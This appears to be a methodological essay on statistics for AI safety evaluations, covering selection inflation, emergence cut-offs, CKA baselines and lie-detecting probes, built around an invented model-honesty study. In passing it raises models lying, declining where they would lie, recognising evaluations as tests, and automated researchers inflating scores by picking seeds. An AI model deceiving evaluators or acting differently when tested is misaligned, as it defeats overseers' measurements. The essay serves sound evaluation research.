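Deliberate misuse makes the average even less informative. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time on every prompt, and another always gives one on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Both fail 1% of the time on average. An attacker who finds one of the second model's bad prompts can reuse it and succeed every time, but no prompt works that reliably on the first model.

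The worst scenario's measured rate can be too high by chance. If a model's true lying rate were 6% in each of 40 scenarios, with 25 answers per scenario, the worst scenario would show a rate of about 18% on average. The team should therefore ask the model the worst scenario's questions again before reporting a rate for it.

### Cut-offs and sudden jumps

A cut-off can make a small change look large. Suppose a model passes a 20-step task only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it passes the task with probability *p*²⁰.

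| Success per step | Steps right, on average | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

When a model's accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.95 on a 20-step task, it gets one more step right on average, but its success rate on the whole task triples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simpler case. A score that rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size becomes a jump from 0 to 1 if researchers record only whether it exceeds a threshold.

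The position of a cut-off can also decide the result. Suppose the invented team counted dishonest scenarios instead of lies.

- If a scenario is dishonest when the model lies in more than half of its answers, the original model has four, the treated model two and the reference model none. The share of the gap closed is 0.50.
- With a cut-off of 70%, A and B fall just below it for the treated model, and the share is 1.
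- With a cut-off of 10%, the original and reference models have four dishonest scenarios each, so there is no gap to close.

#### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 researchers described "emergent abilities", which small language models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had. These raised a safety concern, because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the choice of metric had produced many of the jumps. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under one of two metrics. One gave credit only if the whole answer matched exactly, and the other only if the model ranked the right option first.

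They tested this on arithmetic with GPT-3 models of four sizes. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with size, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell smoothly. The smallest models had seemed unable to do the task partly because the tests had too few questions. With more, even they scored above chance. In the first row of the table above, for example, a model that gets 80% of steps right has a 56% chance of failing all 50 tasks.

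Schaeffer and colleagues concede that their formula wrongly treats digits as independent. The 92% figure would also be stronger evidence if they had compared it with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics.

Later work found jumps in metrics that have no cut-off. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their loss, which measures how badly they predict their training text. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all improved markedly on two sets of exam questions once the loss fell below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length, changed abruptly together.

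Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that doesn't fully support either side. They trained small models from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, depending on whether they had learned to handle longer numbers. The share of models that had learned to do so grew gradually with size. But most studies train only one model per size, so their curves jump whenever the next model happens to fall in the other cluster. The clusters remained when the team scored each answer by the model's highest loss on any one token, which has no cut-off.

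The same clusters appeared in 80 copies of a half-billion-parameter model whose last layers had been reset at random and retrained. On MMLU, some copies scored near 0% and others at least 25%, so an average over them may not be close to any copy's score. Full-size training runs might behave differently, but nobody can afford to repeat them hundreds of times to check.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) conclude in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. They also describe a case in which opposite trends on easy and hard questions cancel out, so average performance looks flat as models grow. A sudden rise in a safety score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the model until researchers have checked a measure without a cut-off.

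The pass rate may still be the right measure of harm. If an attack needs all 20 steps, a model that gets 18 right has not carried it out. The success rate per step is more useful as a warning, because it rises while the pass rate is still close to zero.

### The best of many scores

Researchers often train a model from several random seeds, or try several prompts, and report the best result. Suppose *M* attempts all have the same true score, and their measured scores vary independently around it in a bell curve. If Φ(*x*) is the chance that one score lies less than *x* standard deviations above the true score, the chance that all of them do is Φ(*x*)^*M*. The median best score is at the *x* where this chance equals one half. For 10 attempts, Φ(*x*) must be 0.5^(1/10), or 0.933, so the median best score is 1.50 standard deviations above the true score. For 100 attempts, Φ(*x*) must be 0.993,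 so the median best score is 2.46 standard deviations above it.

The average of the best score is slightly higher:

$$\text{E}[\text{best}] = \int x \, M \, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{M-1}\, dx$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve.

| Attempts | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score, in standard deviations above the mean | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

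When there is no effect, the best of 10 scores is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 above. The gap is smaller if the attempts share some of their noise, for example because they all face the same questions. If every pair of scores has correlation *r*, the gap is multiplied by √(1 − *r*).

Suppose a useless training method gives lying rates that average 12% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 1 point. A team that reports the best of 10 seeds will typically report 10.5%, which closes 19% of the gap to the reference model. With 100 seeds, the team will typically report 9.5%, which closes 31% of the gap. The automated researchers in the weak-to-strong study raised their scores partly by picking seeds. Reporting only the best-matching layer of a network is the same error.

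Some of a winner's lead may be real, since one prompt can be better than another. If true differences and noise both follow bell curves, the real share of the lead equals the reliability of the scores. At a reliability of 0.26, as in the earlier refusal example, about a quarter of the lead would remain on a new test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this prediction on small models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the best of four versions. In nine settings, with 8 to 256 questions for choosing the winner, the share of the lead that remained on held-out questions was about the share predicted from the noise.

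#### Prompts, checkpoints and leaderboards

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured how much choosing the best prompt inflates scores. They used two search programs to look for good prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When the best prompt was chosen and scored on the same questions, its score was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above the team's reference value. For law questions with one of the programs, these scores correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 15 of 44 cases.

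Not all of the 3.1 points is inflation, because the reference value weights the shortlisted prompts almost equally. A prompt that scores 35% gets only 5% more weight than one that scores 30%, so choosing a truly better prompt also counts as an error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules differ. Their baseline that picks a prompt on half of the questions and scores it on the other half is a fairer comparison. Picking and scoring a prompt on the same questions gave an average score 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this baseline.

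Reporting only the best checkpoint can mislead in the same way. On the science test where one model's checkpoints spanned 1.7 points, it might add nearly a point to the score. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging scores over checkpoints consistently made benchmarks more useful for decisions.

The top score on a leaderboard is the highest of many. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, two of 173 entries shared the lead at 79.2%. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that selecting the highest score inflated it by 0.9 percentage points. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than that. Developers can also choose which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies that tested several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers, and published only the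 best. In its simulation, testing 20 versions raised the top Arena score by about 50 points.

### Best of 30 or the mean?

Sometimes an experiment needs to measure the best of several attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 system card gives two figures for a set of creative biology questions that serve as a weak proxy for novel weapons work.

| | Mean score | Best of 30 attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
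| Claude Opus 4 | 0.45 ± 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.37 ± 0.08 | 0.74 |

Anthropic preferred the mean because the answers are hard to verify. An attacker with 30 answers to a question would not know which one was right, so having a right answer among them would be little help.

This reasoning is sound, and it also shows when to prefer a best-of-many score. In its hacking tests, Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of 30 attempts. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, so one success is enough. The biology mean may understate the danger from someone who can test a few answers in a laboratory, whose chance of success would lie between the mean and the best-of-many score.

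Many attempts also raise the score that luck alone can produce. If a question has five true-or-false claims, a blind guess gets all five right 1 time in 32, but at least one of 30 blind guesses does so 61% of the time. A best-of-30 score should therefore be compared with the chance level for 30 attempts.

Whether using the highest of many scores is cautious depends on the claim. Anthropic compiled scores from every training snapshot of Opus 4 to be cautious in its risk assessment. If even the highest score is below a danger threshold, picking the highest can't be the reason. A maximum above the threshold is harder to interpret. On a task that involved training a simulated four-legged robot, one Opus 4 run scored 1.25 against a threshold of 1, although the model generally scored well below it. When a team wants to show an improvement, picking the highest score biases the result towards its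 claim.

### Removing the effect of selection

The easiest remedy is to set the rule before seeing any scores. The hypothetical team could commit to averaging over all its seeds, using the last checkpoint, and calling a scenario dishonest if the lying rate exceeds a stated threshold. This also prevents the team from trying several summaries and keeping the most flattering one.

If the team has to choose a seed or a prompt, it can choose on one set of scenarios and report the score on another. It must split by scenario, not by answer. With only four informative scenarios, a random split into halves would put all four in the same half about 11% of the time. Zhang and colleagues repeat the split many times and average the results, which makes the estimate depend less on any single split.

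Another remedy is to include the selection in the null distribution. If the team reports the best of 10 treated seeds, it should compare that score with the best scores from many draws of 10 seeds trained without the treatment. If scores are normally distributed, a single run must be 1.64 standard deviations better than the untreated mean to reach a p-value of 0.05 in a one-sided test. The best of 10 must be 2.57 better, and the best of 100 must be 3.28 better. With the spread of 1 point assumed above, a lying rate of 10% would be significant for a single planned run but not for the best of 10.

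Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to leaderboards by resampling the tasks:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank the models again. Samples of the full size are unreliable when models are nearly tied.
2. Record how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on all 500 tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), because a smaller sample has more noise, and subtract the result from the leader's score.

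The correction was tested on 14 benchmarks by choosing the leader on half of the tasks and rescoring it on the rest. It reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Adding tasks also reduces the inflation, but slowly. Among closely matched models, the inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it from 0.9 points would take about 2,000 tasks.

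## Similarity scores and probes in high dimensions

Some headline metrics are computed from a model's activations instead of its answers. A token's activations at one layer are the model's internal representation of that token there. To represent a whole prompt, researchers usually take the last token's activations or the average over all tokens. The layer's width is the number of activations per token, so at a width of 4,096, each prompt is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

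Safety researchers compare these representations, for example to see whether two kinds of harmful training change a model in the same way. They also train probes to read attributes from them, in the hope of catching lies that look honest in the model's written output. With thousands of dimensions, a similarity score is often not close to 0, and a probe often does better than guessing, even when there is nothing to find. Readers tend not to expect this.

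### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors *x* and *y* is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. If we rotate the axes so that *x* lies along the first one, and scale *y* to length 1, the similarity is the first coordinate of *y*. The squares of the *d* coordinates add up to 1. For random directions, symmetry means that each coordinate averages 0 and its square averages 1/*d*. The null distribution of the similarity therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*.

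In three dimensions, two random directions have a similarity beyond ±0.10 about 90% of the time. In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of that similarity is 1/64, or about 0.016, so 0.10 is 6.4 standard deviations from zero. Two random directions would practically never produce a value that large, although a reader used to ordinary correlations would dismiss it.

Unlike random directions, real activations vary much more along some directions than others. The spread of their cosine similarities therefore depends on the effective number of dimensions, which is the squared total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the separate directions. If activations of width 4,096 have 40 effective dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine similarity is about 1/√40, or 0.16, and a similarity of 0.10 is unremarkable.

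A shared component causes a larger error. Suppose every activation vector is the sum of a common vector and an individual part, and the individual parts are unrelated. The dot product of two such vectors is roughly the squared length of the common vector, because the other terms nearly cancel. If the common vector accounts for 60% of the squared length, unrelated pairs have a similarity of about 0.6. Subtracting the average vector first removes most of this similarity. With few vectors, however, the subtraction pushes the similarity of unrelated pairs below zero, to an average of −1/(*n* − 1) for *n* vectors, or −0.14 for eight vectors.

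Researchers often compare directions computed as differences between averages, and these directions can share noise. Suppose a team finds a "lying direction" by subtracting a model's average activations on neutral prompts from its average on lies, and a "flattery direction" by subtracting the same neutral average from its average on flattery. If the model's true average activations are the same for lies, flattery and neutral prompts, both directions are just sampling noise. Their expected cosine similarity is still about 0.5 when the three averages are equally noisy, because both directions contain the noise of the neutral average. Using separate neutral prompts for each direction removes this shared noise.

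### Centred kernel alignment

Cosine similarity can't directly compare the activations of two different models, because their axes don't correspond and their widths may differ. Researchers can still check whether prompts that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. The most common measure for this is centred kernel alignment (CKA). *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed it for neural networks and found that it could match corresponding layers of separately trained networks where other measures failed.

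1. Run the same *n* prompts through both models. Put the activations into tables *X* and *Y*, with one row per prompt and one column per dimension.
2. Subtract each column's average from the column.
3. For each model, calculate the dot product of every pair of prompts. This gives two *n*-by-*n* tables.
4. Treat each of these tables as one long list of numbers and take the cosine similarity of the two lists.

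The result equals

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert}$$

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling either model's activations doesn't change it.

What does CKA return when there is no relationship? Suppose that every entry of *X* and *Y* is an independent draw from a standard bell curve and that both models have width *d*. The table *X*ᵀ*Y* has *d*² entries. Each is a sum of products that average zero, and its square averages *n* − 1, so the numerator averages *d*²(*n* − 1). In *X*ᵀ*X*, the *d* diagonal entries are sums of squares and therefore much larger, about *n* − 1 each. Adding up all the squared entries gives an average of *d*(*n* − 1)(*n* + *d*), and the same holds for *Y*ᵀ*Y*. Hence

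$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d^2(n-1)}{d(n-1)(n+d)} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 prompts and a width of 4,096, two models with nothing in common would score 4,096/5,120, or 0.80. Each prompt's dot product with itself is about 4,096, while its dot product with another prompt is typically about 64 in magnitude. The two models' tables of dot products look alike because the largest values in both are on the diagonal.

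*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites an approximation that reduces to *d*/(*n* + *d* + 1) at equal widths, which is practically the same as the formula above. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives a leading-order result that grows as *d*/*n*, which is accurate only when the width is much smaller than the number of prompts. At a width of 4,096, *d*/*n* would be 4, but CKA can't exceed 1.

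Neighbour overlap, which ignores the sizes of distances, has a much lower baseline. For each prompt, researchers find its *k* nearest neighbours among the other prompts in each model and calculate the share that the two models have in common. They then average this share over all *n* prompts. If the models are unrelated, the expected overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), whatever the width, because each neighbour in one model has that chance of also being a neighbour in the other.

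| Width of both models | CKA of noise, *d*/(*n* + *d*) | Leading-order *d*/*n* | Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.01 |

(All rows assume 1,024 prompts.)

When two models differ in width, the CKA baseline is the geometric mean of the baselines for each width. A model of width 1,024 would score 0.58 against unrelated noise of width 2,048, 0.63 at width 4,096 and 0.67 at width 8,192. A team comparing that model with larger and larger language models could mistake this rise for growing agreement.

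These baselines assume that activations vary equally in all directions. If they don't, the effective number of dimensions replaces *d*, and with 40 effective dimensions the baseline falls from 0.80 to 0.04. Researchers therefore have to estimate the baseline from the data rather than from the model's width.

### Debiased CKA

One correction, called debiased CKA, removes the diagonal entries, which compare each prompt with itself, and adjusts the formula accordingly. It averages about 0 for unrelated data at any width and can be slightly negative. Murphy and colleagues tested it on human brain recordings, which typically have many more measurements than pictures. They compared two image-recognition networks with brain scans of people looking at 720 pictures and with magnetic recordings from people looking at 1,854. They then repeated the comparison with the brain responses matched to the wrong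 pictures, and again with random numbers instead of brain responses.

Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer even when the responses were matched to the wrong pictures. Correct matches scored only slightly higher than wrong ones for the brain scans, and the same for the magnetic recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for wrong matches and random numbers, and it showed a small positive similarity for the brain scans and none for the magnetic recordings. Without the wrong matches as a control, a reader would have concluded that both kinds of recording resembled the networks.

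### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from pictures or text. Part of their evidence was that better language models represented captions in ways more similar to how vision models represented the pictures.

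Gröger and colleagues argue that two features of larger models inflate such scores. The first is width, for the reason above. Width inflates scores even when two representations really are related. If their true CKA is 0.25, the estimate from a fixed number of prompts approaches 1 as the width grows. Gröger and colleagues also tested this on real vision models that differed only in width within each family. With 1,024 pictures in every comparison, the score needed to beat chance rose with the combined width of the two models (a correlation of 0.88).

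The second is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers should match, so researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs, and the highest of many scores is inflated even when the models have no real similarity. In simulations with unrelated data, models with 128 layers had higher maximum scores than models with two.

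#### Calibration by shuffling

Their remedy works with any similarity measure.

1. Calculate the similarity for every pair of layers and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the order of the prompts in one model, so that its activations for each prompt are paired with the other model's activations for a random prompt. Use the same shuffle for all its layers.
3. Recalculate the similarity for every pair of layers and again record the highest.
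4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles, at least 200 times.
5. Pool the real score with the shuffled ones, sort them, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold. With 500 shuffles, this is the 476th of 501 scores.
6. Calculate the p-value as one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one, divided by one plus the number of shuffles.
7. Report the calibrated score, which is (score − threshold)/(1 − threshold), or 0 if the score is below the threshold.

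Step 3 is essential, because when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and then picked the best, the score still rose with depth. The procedure takes little computing power, since for most measures a shuffle only rearranges tables that already exist. For CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card.

The calibrated score is the raw score's distance above the threshold, divided by the distance from the threshold to 1. When the threshold is close to 1, small changes in the raw score therefore produce much larger changes in the calibrated score. If the threshold is 0.80, for example, raising the raw score from 0.82 to 0.85 raises the calibrated score from 0.10 to 0.25.

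#### What remained

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models (204 pairs). For each measure, they correlated the similarity scores, before and after calibration, with the language models' capability ranking.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
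| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(Procrustes similarity measures how closely one set of points fits the other after the best possible rotation. It was costly to calibrate, so its figures come from only four of the vision models.)

Much of the trend in measures of the points' overall arrangement disappeared, while the trend in neighbour overlap remained almost unchanged. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the whole geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, because models that agreed on the whole geometry would also agree on neighbours.

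The second row shows why debiasing is not enough. Debiased CKA corrects for width, but its correlation with capability was still 0.65 until the researchers also calibrated the search over layers. However, a correlation of 0.45 for ordinary CKA is still a trend, though a weaker one. The capability ranking also covers only 12 language models from three families, so the 204 pairs are far from independent.

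The rise in similarity with capability faded, but all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than shuffled data, on both CKA and neighbour overlap.

### Neighbours or distances?

Under the Aristotelian hypothesis, models agree on which items are close but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues based the claim about how close items are on a version of CKA that counts only very close points. Its raw scores were near 1 but fell to about zero after calibration. This is weak evidence because nearly everything scores close to 1 on this measure, so it may have been poor at detecting agreement.

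In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested the point more directly. They observed that the earlier comparison had changed two things at once, since neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it links all the samples into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the shortest total length, and then counts the share of links that two models have in common.

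On the same 204 pairs, this measure generally rose with model size even after calibration, and its correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends to global structure. I'm less sure, because a minimum spanning tree always links each sample to its nearest neighbour. At least half of the links are therefore local, so the two measures were bound to agree to some extent. The researchers note that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

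Their result on distances is more convincing. They gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that shrinks as the two models disagree more about its length. At a moderate setting, where a 20% mismatch leaves a link with 16% of its weight, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. At a setting ten times as strict, both fell to about 6%. As You and colleagues say, a stricter measure inevitably lowers the scores somewhat. But the rise with model size also flattened, which strictness alone need not cause.

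Neighbour agreement depends on the number of samples. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number from 1,024 to millions and found that agreement on a small, fixed number of neighbours dropped, while agreement on the nearest 1% stayed stable. This makes sense because the ten nearest of 1,024 samples are about the closest 1%, but the ten nearest of a million are the closest 0.001%. The Aristotelian result therefore concerns fairly coarse neighbourhoods.

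*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend with capability continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. It also finds that vision and language models remain much less similar to each other than models of the same kind are, which makes same-kind similarity a better upper reference point than 1. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations, and that the cause is in the data, so larger models won't fix the misalignment. That counts against a strong Platonic hypothesis but is compatible with the Aristotelian one, because two models' representations can share neighbours even if no linear map aligns them.

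### Similarity from shared inputs

A similarity score higher than every shuffled score shows that two representations are related, but not why. Two networks that process the same inputs may agree only because both preserve similarities already in the inputs. If two prompts share most of their words, for example, almost any language model will give them similar representations. Shuffling destroys this similarity along with every other kind, so the real score is higher than the shuffled ones even if neither network has learned anything.

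Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random image networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained one. On 20 pictures, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a fine-tuned copy of it. Cui and colleagues then removed the part of each network's similarity table that was predictable from the similarities between the raw pictures. After this correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, which is the order one would expect.

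The 0.99 may not be due to shared inputs, because Cui and colleagues used the biased form of CKA. With only 20 pictures, independent noise with 4,096 effective dimensions would score 0.995. Their correction did help in a larger test, where they tried to tell 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, they identified all the trained pairs with corrected CKA, but either none or 28% with ordinary CKA, depending on how they had made the random networks. From the fifth block on, they identified no more than 4% with either version.

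Calibrated CKA can be high for two unrelated random networks if their inputs have structure. It stayed at zero when Gröger and colleagues passed the same Gaussian noise through two such networks, but the noise had no structure for the networks to preserve. For two random linear maps of width *d*, the algebra used above gives a true CKA of about *d*/(*D* + *d*), where *D* is the effective number of dimensions of the inputs. This is near zero only if *D* is much larger than *d*. With 40 effective input dimensions and a width of 4,096, it is 0.99, and shuffling would not show that the networks were random.

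Shared inputs are less of a concern when one model sees pictures and the other sees captions, because patterns in the pixels don't carry over to the text. The concern is greater when a safety team compares two language models on the same prompts, so the team then needs a second null distribution from untrained networks of the same design, like the random transformers used to test sparse autoencoders.

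Shuffling also treats prompts as independent. If the invented team compared its original and treated models on 1,000 answers from 40 scenarios, shuffling single answers would mix them across scenarios. Any two models that can distinguish the scenarios would look significantly similar. Shuffling answers only within each scenario would test whether the models share anything beyond that ability. Gröger and colleagues recommend this kind of restricted shuffling for grouped data.

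A low score can also mislead. As a positive control, Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, compared pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function. One network in each pair is a copy of the other, with its internal neurons rescaled so that the changes cancel out by the output. None of the eight similarity measures that returned a value recovered the exact match. Two others would have, because they ignore every invertible linear change to the activations, but this property makes them unsuitable when the width exceeds the number of prompts. Gröger and colleagues found that one of the two then scores near its maximum even on unrelated data. A low CKA is therefore poor evidence that two models work differently.

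### Error bounds

A similarity score can change with the set of prompts, and a null distribution doesn't measure by how much. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Centered Kernel Distance*. They prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. Even debiased CKA is biased, because it is a ratio, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is not generally unbiased.

They therefore study a distance instead. With *k* and *h* as the two models' centred tables of similarities and ⟨·,·⟩ as the average product of matching entries,

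$$\text{CKD}^2 = \langle k, k\rangle + \langle h, h\rangle - 2\langle k, h\rangle$$

The squared distance involves no division, and it does have an unbiased estimator. To obtain it, Xiong and colleagues leave out not only the terms in which a prompt meets itself, as debiased CKA does, but also those in which a neuron meets itself. For *M* prompts and *N* neurons recorded from each system, the variance of the estimate is at most

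$$C\left[\text{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2\right], \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{M} + \frac{2}{N}$$

where *C* is a constant that depends on how extreme the activations can be. The rate doesn't depend on the number of dimensions of the inputs, so complicated inputs such as natural pictures don't require vastly more data. Since *ε* is a sum, increasing only *M* or only *N* soon stops helping, and the researchers recommend keeping the two about equal. With 100 prompts and a width of 4,096, the prompts contribute 0.0100 to *ε* and the neurons only 0.0005, so a team that studies language models should spend its effort on more prompts.

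The bound gives a rate but can't be used directly as an error bar, because Xiong and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible *C*. To get an interval, they suggest resampling prompts and neurons together, though this is unreliable when the distance is close to zero. Unlike CKA, the distance also changes if one model's activations are simply larger. A CKD of 0 means that the two tables are identical, while a CKA of 0 means that they are unrelated.

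In a comparison of two language models, debiased CKA probably removes most of the bias that matters, because researchers can record every neuron in a layer and only the prompts are a sample. Correcting for the sampling of neurons is more important for brain recordings, which capture a small fraction of the cells. Neither method corrects for the search over layers or for shared inputs.

### Linear probes

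A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results, and adds a constant. If the total is above zero, the probe outputs a label such as "lie". Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples.

With enough dimensions, a probe can fit any labels at all. Let *y* be 1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer. A probe with weights *w* and constant *b* fits *n* examples perfectly if

$$w \cdot x_i + b = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

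This is a set of *n* linear equations with *d* + 1 unknowns. If *n* is at most *d* + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), the equations have a solution for every choice of labels. A probe on activations of width 4,096 can therefore separate up to 4,097 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Beyond that number, the share of possible labellings that a probe can separate declines slowly, and Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that it is still half at 8,194 points.

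If the invented team trained a probe on its 1,000 answers and the probe perfectly separated the lies among them from the honest answers, the team would learn nothing from that result and little from the probe's weights. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many different sets of weights fit equally well, so two probes for the same attribute can point in quite different directions.

Accuracy on held-out answers, which the probe has not seen in training, is therefore necessary. A probe that has memorised random labels does no better than guessing on new examples. But held-out accuracy isn't sufficient, because the probe may have learned something that only correlates with the attribute. In the original model, 96 of the 120 lies are in scenarios A to D. A probe that labelled every answer in those four scenarios a lie and every other answer honest would be right on 97.2% of the 1,000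 answers, compared with 88% for always answering "honest", even though it would be detecting the scenario rather than honesty.

Holding out whole scenarios makes this harder, but a probe trained on A, B and C may still recognise D if all tempting scenarios resemble one another. A stricter test compares answers within a scenario. The treated model lied in 17 of its 25 answers to each of scenarios A and B. The team could train the probe on other scenarios and check whether it scores the 17 lies higher than the other eight answers to the same scenario, excluding any refusals.

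#### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels, and subtracted this control probe's accuracy from the original probe's accuracy on the real task. They called the difference selectivity.

For the invented team, the procedure would be as follows.

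1. Pick four of the 40 scenarios at random and label all their answers "lie". Label all other answers "honest".
2. Train the same kind of probe on some answers from every scenario and test it on the rest.
3. Repeat this with other random sets of four scenarios.
4. Compare the results with the probe's accuracy on the real labels.

If the control probes also reach about 97%, the real probe's score can come entirely from recognising scenarios. All answers to a scenario must share the same random label. If the team drew a new label for every answer, no control probe could predict the held-out labels better than chance, and the real probe would pass the control even if it only recognised scenarios.

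#### Random directions

Random directions are another baseline for a probe. Suppose lies and honest answers are equally common, and their average activations are 6 standard deviations apart along the best direction. If the activations vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions, a probe along that direction is right 99.9% of the time. Along a random direction, the averages are typically only 1/64 as far apart, or 0.09 standard deviations, and a probe is right about 52% of the time.

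If random directions do much better than that on real activations, lies and honest answers probably differ along one of the few directions in which activations vary most. This could happen if the lies and honest answers differ in subject or length. The probe's high accuracy is then weaker evidence that it detects lying in particular.

To test whether the model uses the information a probe reads, the team can add the probe's direction to the model's activations and see whether the lying rate changes. It should compare the result with the effect of adding random directions of the same length, since any large enough push may disrupt the model's answers. The random directions should come from the directions in which real activations vary, because a push in a direction the model never uses may have no effect, making it too easy for the probe's direction to show a larger one.

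## What to report, and what to claim when a check fails

Readers can't judge a headline of "75% of the gap closed" without other information, most of which the team already has. The table lists what the team should report with the number, filled in for the invented case.

| To report | Invented case |
|---|---|
| Claim and construct | The training method makes the model more honest, meaning that it reports what it believes |
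| Counts per unit | 40 scenarios with 25 answers each. Lies in A, B, C, D and the other 36 together: 24, 24, 24, 24, 24 (original); 17, 17, 1, 1, 24 (treated); 4, 4, 4, 4, 24 (reference). Refusals: 0, 80, 0 |
| Both reference points | 12% (standard error 4.5 points) and 4% (0.7 points) |
| Interval and its unit | With scenarios as units, a fall of 6 ± 6.7 points and a share between −1.0 and 2.5 |
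| Controls | 80 random refusals give a share of 0.12. Removing half of the real lies lowers the measured rate by 37.5% |
| Judge error | Catches 90% of lies and flags 3% of honest answers. Not measured separately for scenarios A to D or for the treated model |
| Selection rule | One training run, so no choice of seeds. The team singled out A to D after seeing the results |

The last item is the value that each rival explanation predicts for the share of the gap.

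| Rival explanation | Predicted share | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0 | Ruled out for these 40 scenarios, but not for the pool they came from |
| The model declines at random | 0.12 | Ruled out |
| The model declines where it would have lied | 0.75 | Open until the team asks the declined questions again |
| The model recognises the tempting scenarios as tests | Up to 0.75 | Open until the team disguises them |
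| The judge misses more lies in the new style | Up to 0.75 | Open until the team tests the judge on that style |

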